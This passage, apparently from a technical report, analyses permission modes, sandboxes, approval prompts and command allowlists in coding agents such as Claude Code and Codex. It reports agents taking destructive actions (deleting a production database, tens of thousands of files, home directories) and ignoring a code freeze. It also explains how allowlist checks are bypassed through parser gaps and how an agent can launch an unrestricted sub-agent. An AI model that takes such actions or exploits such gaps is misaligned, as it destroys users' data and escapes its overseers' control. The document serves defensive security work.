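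The most common problem is that the agent could reach live data from where it worked. At PocketOS, staging and production were separate environments, but a single token worked on both. The test copy of the stock-option software was in a separate folder, but it contained paths back to the original. In both cases the separation looked real to someone browsing the project, but it did not stop the agent's commands from reaching live data.

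Excessive rights made the mistakes more damaging. Crane needed a token for managing domains and got one that could also delete volumes. The local agents had the developer's full rights to the disk, although they needed to write only to a project and some temporary files. Crane's proposal that a person confirm every destructive API call would have helped at PocketOS. It has no direct equivalent for local deletions, because the operating system doesn't require confirmation, so file limits have to prevent them instead.

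Backups helped when the agent's permissions didn't cover them. Railway's off-site copies survived a request that removed the customer's own backups from view, whereas the local Git repository was inside the directory tree the script was deleting. A backup stored next to the data can protect against a bad edit, but deleting the whole disk or folder removes both.

Written rules failed in more than one way. Replit's agent apparently violated an explicit freeze. The agent that deleted the 48,218 files seems to have tried to obey, since it worked on a copy and wrote a check meant to keep its script from following links. A model that followed instructions more faithfully might have prevented the first loss but would not have prevented the second, because that agent was wrong about which files its script would delete.

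## Permission modes, from asking every time to never asking

Permission modes range from one in which the harness asks before almost every command and edit to full access, which most of the users who lost their home directories to Codex had turned on. The user chooses the mode with a command-line flag, a menu or a settings file. The model can't change it on request. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, asking Claude in chat to switch modes doesn't work.

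### How the harness decides on a tool call

A mode is only a baseline, to which users can add stored rules. Claude Code has deny rules, ask rules that force a prompt, and allow rules. According to Anthropic, it checks them in that order and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a developer denies every command of `aws`, the program that controls an Amazon cloud account, and then allows the one that only lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks the listing. To permit it, the developer has to replace the deny rule with narrower ones. This is inconvenient, but it means that a forgotten allow rule can't override a deny rule.

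Codex has rules that allow, prompt for or forbid commands based on how they begin. When these rules conflict, the most restrictive decision applies, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*.

According to Anthropic, agents built with its software kit apply the permission mode after the deny rules and before the allow rules. The unrestricted mode, `bypassPermissions`, approves every call that reaches it. In the stricter modes, the call goes on to the allow rules and, if none matches, to the user or a program that answers for the user. Deny rules therefore still work in unrestricted mode, but allow rules have no effect. Explicit ask rules also still work in that mode.

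In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides every other rule, but not necessarily mods, which are user-installed extensions whose code runs inside the program. On a machine with neither company-managed settings nor a login from a Team or Enterprise plan, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

### How long an approval lasts

When Claude Code asks for permission to run `npm test`, the user can approve the command once or choose "don't ask again" for `npm test *`. The asterisk stands for any further text, so the stored rule is slightly broader than the command on the screen. Claude Code normally saves the rule in a settings file at the root of the repository, so it outlasts the session. If the approved line combines several commands, Claude Code saves up to five rules, one for each part that needed approval. It offers only one-time approval when the prompt can't show everything that a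 stored rule would allow.

A rule in the user's personal settings file applies in every project, while a rule in the project's shared file applies to every colleague who downloads the repository. A stranger may have written that shared file, so Claude Code applies its allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them. Anthropic also prevents a project's settings from starting a session in unrestricted or auto mode, because otherwise downloading a project could be enough to switch off the prompts.

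A deny rule in either the personal file or the project file blocks a call, even if the other file allows it.

### Settings an administrator can lock

A developer who controls a setting can also undo it. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, compares project instructions, permission rules, sandboxes and company-managed policy, and concludes that managed policy is the only one users can't unset. The first decision he lists for an organization is which permission mode each group of staff gets by default and who may change it.

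In Claude Code, users cannot override a managed permission rule with their settings file or a command-line flag. An administrator can disable auto mode or unrestricted mode, or make the company's permission rules the only ones that apply.

In Codex, administrators can set managed defaults, which users can change during a session, and requirements, which they can't. Administrators can rule out full access by requiring one of the two stricter sandbox modes and an approval policy that still allows prompts. If a developer's configuration conflicts with these requirements, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the developer. Administrators can also add command rules, but only to require a prompt or forbid a command.

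When a company sets these requirements through OpenAI's online service, Codex looks for a valid copy on the machine and, if there is none, tries to download one. If the download fails, Codex continues without the requirements. Companies can also install them as a file on each machine, which is the better choice for a limit that must always hold because it doesn't depend on a download, provided that developers can't edit the file.

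### Codex's two settings

Many products present permissions as a single scale from cautious to free. Codex keeps its sandbox mode and its approval policy as two separate settings, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the ways to combine them. The sandbox mode has three common values:

- `read-only` lets the agent read files, but edits, commands and network access need approval.
- `workspace-write` also lets it edit files and run commands in the workspace, which includes temporary directories. Network access is off by default.
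- `danger-full-access` removes the file and network limits.

The approval policy also has three:

- `untrusted` runs only commands that Codex recognizes as safe reading operations and asks about the rest.
- `on-request` lets the agent work inside the sandbox and ask when it needs to go beyond it.
- `never` turns prompts off.

The effect of the policy `never` depends on the sandbox mode. It gives the loosest combination with `danger-full-access` and the strictest with `read-only`, where the agent can read and report but nobody can grant it more access by mistake. The four steps of the web-shop task show how much the combination matters.

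Codex recommends **`workspace-write` with `on-request`** for a folder under version control. The edit and the test run need no approval. The installation needs the network, so Codex asks first. It also asks before the agent commits the change (records it in the project's history), because Codex keeps the `.git` directory, which holds that history, read-only even inside the workspace. The push needs the network too, so Codex asks again. The developer gets about three prompts, each for an action outside the sandbox's limits. With `untrusted` instead of `on-request`, the test run would also need approval.

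**`workspace-write` with `never`** keeps the same boundary, but the agent can't ask for permission to cross it. The installation fails, so the agent has to calculate the delivery dates without the library or give up. If it finds a solution, it can edit the file and run the tests, but it can't commit or push, so the developer has to do that by hand. The agent can still ruin files in the workspace, but the committed versions are safe because the Git history is read-only. Similar protection would have helped the developer who lost 48,218 files and most of the local Git repository.

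With **`danger-full-access` and `never`**, the agent runs all four steps immediately with the developer's rights, and only limits at the target, such as the rights of the stored key, still apply. Full access also switches Codex's web search by default from a stored index of pages to live pages, which exposes the agent to more text from strangers.

Codex recommends `read-only` for folders without version control, a sensible default because nothing there keeps earlier versions of the files. Codex also has a more detailed approval policy that still shows the user some kinds of prompt and automatically rejects the others.

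### The modes of Codex and Claude Code compared

Claude Code has six permission modes, and its shell sandbox is a separate option. A user who combines the cautious Manual mode with the sandbox and lets most sandboxed commands run without prompts gets something close to Codex's `workspace-write` with `on-request`. The table lists Codex's main combinations as OpenAI documented them in mid-2026 and Claude Code's modes as of November 2026.

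| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions | Where it is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex: `read-only`, `on-request` | Reading files | Codex asks | Recommended in folders without version control |
| Codex: `workspace-write`, `on-request` | Reading, editing and running commands in the workspace, without network access | Codex asks | Recommended in folders under version control |
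| Codex: `danger-full-access`, `never` | Everything | Nothing is left to ask about: the sandbox and the prompts are both off | Nowhere |
| Claude Code: Manual | Reading, including commands that only read | Claude Code asks | Headless runs |
| Claude Code: `acceptEdits` | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the working directory | Claude Code asks | Nowhere |
| Claude Code: `plan` | Reading, plus commands that the automated reviewer approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan | Nowhere |
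| Claude Code: `auto` | Reading, edits in the working directory, and whatever the automated reviewer approves | Claude Code blocks them, and asks after repeated blocks | Interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor |
| Claude Code: `dontAsk` | Reading, plus actions approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them | Nowhere |
| Claude Code: `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything | A few actions still trigger a prompt or a refusal | Nowhere |

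Manual mode was Claude Code's built-in default until August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its subscription plans. From version 2.1.283, auto mode became the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health data. Older guides that describe Claude Code as asking before each command may therefore be wrong about new installations.

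The names of the modes can also mislead. `acceptEdits` also approves `rm`, which deletes files, inside the working directory. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan, but Claude Code doesn't enforce that block if the user started a terminal session with unrestricted mode available. The model is still instructed not to edit, but any edit it attempts runs without a prompt. A developer who wants the protection that Replit's planning mode promised should start the session without unrestricted mode available.

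Unrestricted mode removes different protections in the two products. OpenAI's flag for it turns off both the approval prompts and the sandbox. In Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` turns off the prompts, the automated reviewer and the extra checks on sensitive files, such as shell startup files. The shell sandbox can stay on, but by default the agent may retry a sandboxed command outside it, and unrestricted mode can approve that retry without a prompt. Users who rely on the sandbox in this mode have to turn on its strict setting, which disables these retries.

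Even in unrestricted mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a deletion command that it recognizes as targeting the home directory, the whole disk or the working directory. This guards against accidents like the home directory deletions described above. If nobody answers a terminal prompt within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command. The check covers only two deletion commands and can miss some forms of those, so Anthropic warns that it doesn't replace a sandbox. Users can also switch the check off by setting a variable.

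### Runs with nobody to answer

In a headless run, such as when a build server starts an agent every night, a permission prompt would wait forever for an answer, so the harness has to approve or refuse the request automatically. Refusing may leave the task unfinished, while approving gives the agent the most freedom when nobody is watching.

Since version 2.1.302, a headless Claude Code run with no stated mode starts in Manual mode, and the harness denies any call that would need approval unless a rule or a developer-supplied program approves it. If the web shop runs the agent this way with no rules, the agent can find the cause of the failing test but can't fix it. The developer can allow file edits and the exact command `npm test`, and leave installation and pushing blocked. Anthropic suggests the `dontAsk` mode for such runs because it blocks everything outside a list prepared in advance.

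Before that version, some headless runs could start in auto mode if they didn't download Anthropic's feature settings, for instance because someone had disabled usage reporting. The same build script could therefore run with different permissions on two machines. Setting the mode explicitly in the script avoids this.

In auto mode, an interactive user gets a prompt the first time the agent uses a file tool to read outside its working directories. In a headless run, no prompt appears and the read goes ahead unless a separate setting forbids it. If the build server keeps deployment keys outside those directories, the developer should explicitly forbid such reads or keep the keys off the machine.

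Codex relies more on the sandbox. OpenAI recommends its `exec` command with `workspace-write` for headless work, and lists `read-only` with `never` for automated jobs that only need to read. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits whether or not a person is present, so they don't depend on approval prompts.

Pi, the small harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined, has no permission prompts, so it is just as permissive in a headless run as in an interactive one.

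### Why developers switch limits off

OpenAI attributes much of the risk to the restrictions themselves. Trębacz and colleagues write that restrictions frustrate users and often make long background sessions impossible, and that frustrated users respond in three dangerous ways. Some switch to full access. Others store allow rules so broad that they cover almost any program. The rest keep the prompts but approve commands they don't understand or no longer read carefully.

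In their sample of 10,000 actions, manual approval mode would have interrupted the user 720 times, or about once every fourteen actions. At that rate, a request that takes 300 tool calls would produce more than twenty prompts. A developer who starts the agent and goes to lunch may come back to find it still waiting for the first approval.

One configuration file that the OpenAI team found combined these routes, with a permanent approval for starting another Codex without a sandbox or prompts. The first agent was nominally restricted but could start an unrestricted one at any time. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks this kind of launch by default.

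In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% figure doesn't show how many users had used bypass mode, because it also counts those who only stored an approval for a command such as `npm test`. Such an approval removes one repetitive prompt, while bypass mode removes nearly all permission prompts.

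The 25% figure is the more worrying of the two because it covers sessions that began with almost no checks. But it counts sessions rather than people, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may also have run in containers, where Anthropic considers bypass mode appropriate. Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions that ran in this mode on an ordinary machine with real credentials, which is the figure that matters for safety.

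The figures also don't show why users made these choices. Frustration is the most plausible reason, and Anthropic says that one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing all checks. However, both companies published their accounts to promote automated reviewers, so they had a reason to stress how badly prompts work. The problems they describe also support a cheaper remedy, a sandbox that allows normal work so that fewer actions need approval.

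### When unrestricted mode is reasonable

Approval prompts protect whatever a command could damage or disclose. They protect very little when an agent works in a disposable environment that contains only a fresh copy of the project, and removing them lets the agent work for hours without supervision. If the agent deletes everything, the developer can start a new environment. Anthropic therefore advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines without internet access.

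Developers can also have a technical reason to turn off Codex's sandbox. On Linux, the sandbox needs certain kernel functions that a container may block. In that case, OpenAI advises running Codex with full access inside the container, which then provides the isolation. If the container permits those functions, the developer can keep both the sandbox and the container.

The argument depends on what else is in the environment. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available there, including Codex's own credentials, so it recommends this arrangement only for trusted repositories. A container would not have protected PocketOS either if the token had been among the files copied into it and the agent could still reach Railway.

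For the web shop, a disposable environment should contain a copy of the code and invented customer data, but no key for the code-hosting server or the live database. Nothing in it should be the only copy. It should not be able to write to folders on the developer's machine, because changes there remain after the container is deleted. OpenAI's example container keeps Codex's configuration and the command history in permanent storage, so deleting that container does not remove everything the agent could have changed.

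Anthropic's condition of no internet access is hard to meet literally, because a harness inside the container has to reach the model. In practice, the developer has to limit the network to the model's server and perhaps a package registry. The attack on Claude Cowork worked through such an approved server, so the environment should contain only data that the developer could accept being leaked. If a company's source code is secret, that may rule out unrestricted mode even in a well-built container.

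The finished code also has to leave the environment eventually. If the developer copies the changes to a laptop and runs `npm test` there, the agent's code runs outside the container with the developer's full rights. The developer should read the changes before running them, and repeat the tests in another disposable environment if the date library or anything else in the project came from a stranger.

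## Why people approve prompts without reading them

An approval prompt limits damage only if the user reads it, works out what the command would do and is willing to refuse. Researchers studied how people respond to such requests on phones and in web browsers about a decade before coding agents came into common use. They found that most users heeded some warnings, contrary to the common belief that people click through everything, but that hardly anyone read others.

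### Phone permissions

In 2012, Android phones listed the permissions an app requested, such as access to contacts, on the last page before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether the list informed users. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones, without revealing that the study was about security.

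In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The rate was similar in the observed group, where four of the 24 people whose attention the researchers assessed looked at the permissions list. Ten others knew about the list but skipped it, and ten didn't know it existed.

Few people understood the list of permissions, so reading it would not have been enough. Survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. Many seemed to go by the large category headings. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as chose the correct answer. In the observed group, 9 of 25 correctly judged whether an app on their phone could send text messages, which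 is no better than guessing. One person who got it wrong had some experience developing Android apps. He didn't know whether text messages had a separate permission, so he assumed that the permissions on the screen covered them.

Permissions did help five of the 25, who sometimes paid attention to them and understood them reasonably well. Two of those five had cancelled an installation because of them. In the survey, 57% said they had cancelled one for this reason, but Felt and colleagues warn that this figure may be inflated. Developers asked whether they read their agent's prompts would probably give similarly flattering answers.

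### Browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage data responded to 25.4 million warnings during ordinary browsing. Some warnings were about sites known to spread malware or to imitate other sites to steal passwords (phishing). Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not verify a server's identity. That can mean an attacker is intercepting the connection, but it often means only that the site's owner made a configuration mistake.

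| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users turned back at five of the six warnings. The exception was Chrome's SSL warning, which users ignored about twice as often as Firefox's. Akhawe and Felt conclude that the design of a warning can greatly change what people do.

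The wording and appearance probably explain only part of that gap. Firefox's page had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, but Firefox also saved a user's decision to continue, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one misconfigured site and continues to another nine times. Firefox would record one refusal and one click-through, a rate of 50%, while Chrome would record nine click-throughs out of ten. Chrome also blocked users from continuing to some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figure excludes warnings that people might have taken more seriously. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this exclusion could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

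Requiring more clicks to get past a browser warning seems to have had little effect. Chrome users continued past SSL warnings more often than Firefox users, which fits with Chrome requiring one click and Firefox three. But Chrome users also continued more often past malware and phishing warnings, where Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on an SSL warning, 84% also made the third. People may decide once and make the remaining clicks only to carry out that decision. If so, asking developers to confirm a command they have already approved would add little protection.

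### Why attention fades

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. In the phone study, three of the ten people who knew about the permission list but skipped it said they used to read it. Another participant had stopped worrying about apps that asked for her location because so many did. In Chrome, the most common SSL error made up 56% of SSL warnings. Users continued past it 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates, which were less common. They also did so faster, with about half of the click-throughs coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. These comparisons fit habituation but don't prove it, because an expired certificate may also surprise people who have used the site without trouble before.

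Prompts also interrupt what people are doing. Android's designers put the permission list at installation partly because they expected constant prompts during use to make people accept anything. But users dismissed that list too, and they could not yet see what the app would use each permission for. Asking at every use would have been unworkable. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* estimates that leaving users only a tenth of the decisions would have interrupted them every three minutes.

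Prompts often name a technical resource without explaining what could go wrong. Android asked for permission to "read phone state and identity", and users had to work out for themselves why that might matter. Felt and colleagues recommend describing the risk instead, so that "full Internet access" might become "use your data plan". Links to further explanation are a poor substitute, since Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of SSL warnings.

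Finally, most prompts involve no real danger. The browsers' warnings about malware and phishing were almost always correct, and most people obeyed them. SSL warnings had many harmless causes, and people ignored them more often. The warnings differed in other ways too, but a person who has seen many false alarms has good reason to expect another.

Suppose a developer sees 50 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A dangerous prompt then appears about once every 20 working days. If reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, the developer spends nearly three hours reading harmless prompts for each dangerous one. Skipping the reading saves time every day and usually causes no visible harm, so the developer gets almost no feedback that would correct the habit.

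### When an earlier answer no longer fits

Android later began prompting users the first time an app tried to use a sensitive type of data, and then applied the answer to every later request. "Don't ask again" in a coding agent works similarly. It reduces prompts, but the user might have answered differently in other circumstances.

In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week. The phones logged when apps used protected data and sometimes took a screenshot as it happened. In one case, Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks while the person was playing Solitaire. The researchers later showed participants some of the screenshots and asked whether they would have wanted to refuse the request. Participants said they would have blocked over a third of the requests. Their answers depended mainly on how sensitive they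 considered the data and whether they understood why the app needed it.

The later study followed 131 people for an average of 32 days and asked them about requests that had just occurred. They said they would have blocked 60% of them. Reusing a person's first answer matched their later answers 84% of the time. A program that learned from each person's past decisions and behavior, and asked only when unsure, matched them 96.8% of the time.

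Wijesekera and colleagues told participants that their answers would have no effect on the phone, so refusing had no consequences for them. A developer who refuses a command delays work that they asked the agent to do. The 60% figure therefore doesn't mean that phone users are more careful than developers. The finding about reused answers is more relevant to coding agents, because the same stored rule may match a push to a side branch and a push to the main branch, even though the developer would want to allow only one of them.

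### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In an August post it put the figure at 97%, without explaining the difference. In that post, Anthropic took the high rate as a sign that many users approve reflexively, though it acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If so, attentive users would approve nearly all prompts too.

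When dangerous commands are rare, the approval rate is almost useless for judging whether users would notice one. Let *d* be the share of prompted commands that are dangerous, *f* the share of harmless commands that users refuse, and *m* the share of dangerous commands that they approve. The approval rate is then (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *dm*. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones because they want something done differently. The approval rate is 96.9% if they catch every dangerous command and 97.0% if they miss every one.

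Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and takes this as evidence that they scrutinize plans more closely than commands. That is plausible, but developers also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may reject a safe plan because it takes the wrong approach, and rejection is a natural way to ask for changes. A command is usually a small step in work the developer has already requested, so there is less to disagree with.

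The figure does show that Claude Code users don't approve everything. They may engage more with a plan because it concerns the result they want and comes before the work begins. But approving a plan can't replace checks on individual commands. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database in response to an obstacle during the task, and a plan written at the start would probably not have mentioned the deletion.

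### A dangerous command planted in a coding session

A better test of attention is to show people a command they should refuse and record what they do. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

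Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Sampling error on the human figure is about two percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the difference.

The testers caught few of the commands that auto mode missed. Auto mode allowed 116 commands it should have blocked, and the testers refused only 6 of them, or about 5%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have brought back all the prompts.

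Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The post doesn't say whether the planted command's timing was random. If it wasn't, testers who clicked through quickly could be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 prompts.

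Fatigue within a session also can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from other software, failed to understand the command, or thought that nothing in the test environment was worth protecting.

The test environment is the biggest reason to doubt that the 13.6% applies to developers at work. The testers were not using their own code, and a destructive command would not have destroyed anything they owned. Earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings, which Akhawe and Felt review, had the same problem. In a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues with 57 people, 53% clicked through a warning on a banking site, compared with 36% of those who used their own passwords. In a later study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, more than 40% of participants said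 the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

Other features of the study could have made people look better than they are. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the request that deleted the PocketOS database.

The comparison with auto mode also has weaknesses. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and didn't say in its post who chose the dangerous commands or how often the testers and auto mode refused harmless ones. The refusal rate matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Clearly dangerous commands may also be easier for an automated reviewer to catch, since auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

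In March, Anthropic wrote that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode was "arguably a regression". The August study doesn't contradict this, because it measured what a large group of testers typically did, not what a careful developer could do. More realistic conditions would probably narrow the gap of 75 percentage points but not reverse it, because it is so wide. A team that relies on prompts should assume that its developers will approve many dangerous commands, and could plant harmless test prompts to find out how many.

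### How coding agents differ from phones and browsers

The conditions that weakened people's attention to prompts on phones and in browsers also apply to coding agents. Prompts are frequent, they interrupt the developer's work, and most concern harmless actions. Coding agent prompts can also be less informative than browser warnings. A browser shows a warning because it has found a specific problem, while a coding agent may show a prompt only because no stored rule covers the command, so the developer learns little from the prompt about how dangerous the command is.

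Shell commands also vary without limit, because they can combine any number of programs, options and file names. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, and a careful user could in principle have learned the important ones, but a developer who has approved hundreds of command prompts may still meet a new kind. The changing text could make prompts harder to ignore, but a developer who has stopped reading it won't notice the change, because the dialog and buttons stay the same.

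Unlike most phone users, developers can often understand the command they are asked to approve, but this helps only if they read it. In the browser study, Akhawe and Felt treated the use of Linux or an early test version of the browser as a rough sign of technical skill, and these groups often ignored warnings at higher rates than other users. Among Firefox users, 34.8% of those on Linux continued past phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows. Linux offers no special protection against phishing, so its users had no obvious reason to feel safer. Among Chrome users, however, those on Linux heeded malware warnings more often than those on Windows.

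A developer may read every word of a prompt and still not know what the command will do, as with `npm test` or the deletion of a folder that contains links to live files. This limits how much the advice from the phone study can help. Android's designers could describe the risk of each permission in advance, but a harness would have to work out the consequences of each new command. If it used a model to describe them, the description could contain the same mistake as the command or repeat a false explanation planted by an attacker.

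For some actions, though, the harness can reliably show the consequence in the prompt. If it checks the destination of a push, it can show that the changes will go to the main branch, or that the repository is public. A hosting provider can name the database on a disk before deleting the disk. The developer can then compare this information with what they intended. Such prompts are also likely to get more attention if a sandbox keeps the number of prompts low.

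## Command allowlists and how they fail

Allow rules are the simplest way to reduce prompts. An allowlist is a set of these rules, and commands it doesn't cover go to the user or an automated reviewer. A denylist names commands that the harness must refuse. Both require the harness to predict from a command's text what the command will do.

### How a harness matches a command

Claude Code's rules use an asterisk to stand for any text, so `git log *` allows commands that display a project's history, while `git *` allows every git command, including a push. Codex checks whether a command begins with a stored sequence of words.

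Comparing whole lines this way would be unsafe because one line can contain several commands, so a deletion added to the end of a permitted command would run with it. Both harnesses therefore try to split the line first. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs a combined command without a prompt only if each part matches an allow rule or is on a built-in list of read-only commands. It applies a deny rule if any part matches, even one nested inside another command. It also ignores some harmless prefixes, such as a time limit, and applies the rules for file edits to any file that the line redirects output to.

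OpenAI's *Rules* documentation page for Codex describes a more cautious method. Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by basic operators. If the line contains variables, wildcards or redirections, Codex treats it as one command, so a rule for one of its parts doesn't approve the whole line. This causes some extra approval prompts, but the harness doesn't have to predict what those features will do.

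Once the harness approves a command, it normally passes the original text to a shell, which parses the line again by its own rules. Each program the shell starts then interprets its own arguments. The harness has to predict both steps correctly. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines three allowlist flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Its developers patched them as separate bugs within three days in February, but the analysis traces all three to the assumption that parsing a command's text reveals everything about it that matters for security.

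### Comparing the check with what the shell did

In a November 2026 preprint, Li measured how often such predictions fail. The testing program, ParseGap, gives each command to an agent's unmodified checker and separately runs the same text in Bash, inside a container with no network. It records which programs start and which files change. A case counts as a failure only if the checker allows a command that then does something the policy forbids, so malformed commands that do nothing don't count as failures.

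The main policy was read-only, allowing 18 common programs for inspecting files and restricted forms of a few other commands. Li found 17 separate causes of failure across eight agents. Two were permissive defaults for headless runs rather than defects. Most of the defects fall into three groups.

Li attributes seven of the 17 causes to parsing differences. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI use the same open-source library to parse shell text. A bug in it could make a second command look like part of an allowed one, so even an explicit deny rule for the hidden command had no effect. In a test of 968 attack commands, many with complicated syntax, Roo Code, Cline and Qwen Code allowed 43% to 46%, while Codex, Continue and Mistral Vibe allowed less than 3%. Qwen Code's parser had correctly flagged many of these commands as needing approval, but matching allow rules overrode the flags.

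**A permitted program can do more than the rule's author expected.** Many programs for inspecting files have options that write to a file or start another program. A check that doesn't account for these options can fail even when the harness parses the command the same way the shell does. The agents allowed between 9 and 47 of 55 such cases. Mistral Vibe allowed 20, even though it has hand-written checks for 15 individual programs.

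In Codex CLI, a command whose parts all matched allow rules ran without the operating-system sandbox, even when the user had selected read-only mode. This affected 39 of the 55 cases. When Li ran the same 55 commands inside Codex's read-only sandbox without the allow rules, none made a lasting change to a file.

This last behavior, which Li classifies as a defect, is at least partly intentional. OpenAI defines the decision `allow` as running a command outside the sandbox without a prompt, and its *Running Codex safely* describes using such rules within the company for common harmless commands. Still, a user who selects read-only mode and then allows a few inspection programs could reasonably expect those programs to remain read-only.

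The web-shop developer could easily make this mistake. With Codex's recommended settings, `npm test` already runs inside the sandbox without a prompt. Adding an allow rule for it wouldn't eliminate any prompts, but as OpenAI defines allow rules, it would move the tests, and all the project code they run, outside the sandbox.

The table compares the agents on the 55 cases and on two sets of ordinary commands. In the second column, lower numbers mean that fewer commands forbidden by the read-only policy got through. In the third, lower numbers mean fewer unnecessary prompts.

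| Agent | Cases of permitted programs with harmful options allowed, of 55 | Ordinary commands outside the policy allowed, of 316 | Harmless read-only commands held for approval, of 161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 47 | 53 | 3 |
| Cline | 44 | 219 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 39 | 6 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 48 | 4 |
| Roo Code | 41 | 12 | 4 |
| Codex CLI | 39 | 2 | 37 |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 2 | 28 |
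| Continue | 9 | 18 | 18 |

Cline's last two figures come from a check that Li couldn't match to the common policy, so they aren't directly comparable. Among the other agents, Codex and Mistral Vibe let through the fewest forbidden commands but interrupted harmless work most often.

Li also had two language models operate the real agents. A forbidden or otherwise targeted effect occurred with all 16 combinations of agent and model, and 14 of them used rules meant to prevent it. The prompts directly asked the models to run the test commands, so the trials show that the failures can occur in the finished products but not how often they would occur in normal work. In 9 of the 13 trials that produced no such effect, the model made no shell call, so the harness had no command to check.

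Failures of this kind were already common. Li counts 171 public security advisories about bypasses of shell approval from July 2025 through October 2026. Of these, 113 concern OpenClaw and 58 concern ten mainstream coding agents. An advisory exists only if someone looks for a flaw, finds it and publishes it, so these counts don't show which products are safer.

Li reported the newly discovered defects to the vendors and to the maintainers of the parsing library on 22 November 2026, under a 90-day disclosure window that ends in February 2027. The preprint omits the exact inputs for defects that were still unpatched. Roo Code and Continue had been archived by then, so fixes for those two are unlikely.

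### Rules that allow almost anything

An attacker doesn't need a parsing flaw if the developer has stored a rule that already permits almost everything. This happens easily with interpreters, which are programs such as Python and Node that run code in a particular language. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` lets the agent do almost anything the developer's account can do, because Python code can delete files, open network connections and start other programs, including a shell.

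The problem is less obvious with development tools that set up an environment and then run whatever command follows. A rule that names such a tool and ends with an asterisk allows any command passed to the tool. Anthropic advises writing a rule that includes both the tool and the exact command it should run.

Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own shell allow rule as of June 2026, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one with almost no limit. If they are shares of the rule-writers, they amount to about 2% and 21% of active users.

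OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`, but give no percentage. The consequences are worse in Codex because these commands also run outside the sandbox.

Users tend to approve broad rules because an agent may write a slightly different Python command each time. A broad rule stops these repeated prompts, but approving exact commands doesn't. The harness can also encourage this habit. Codex may suggest a rule when it asks to run something outside the sandbox, and OpenAI tells users to check the suggestion carefully before accepting it. That advice depends on users paying close attention, which they often don't do with prompts.

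Claude Code's auto mode sets aside allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so that the automated reviewer still checks those commands. To recognize these rules, it relies on a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) worked out the list by experiment and found that it omitted a standard text-processing program that can also start a shell. They reported the gap to Anthropic. It affects only users who have allowed that program, but it shows how hard it is, even for a vendor, to list every dangerous program.

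### Why denylists are harder to complete

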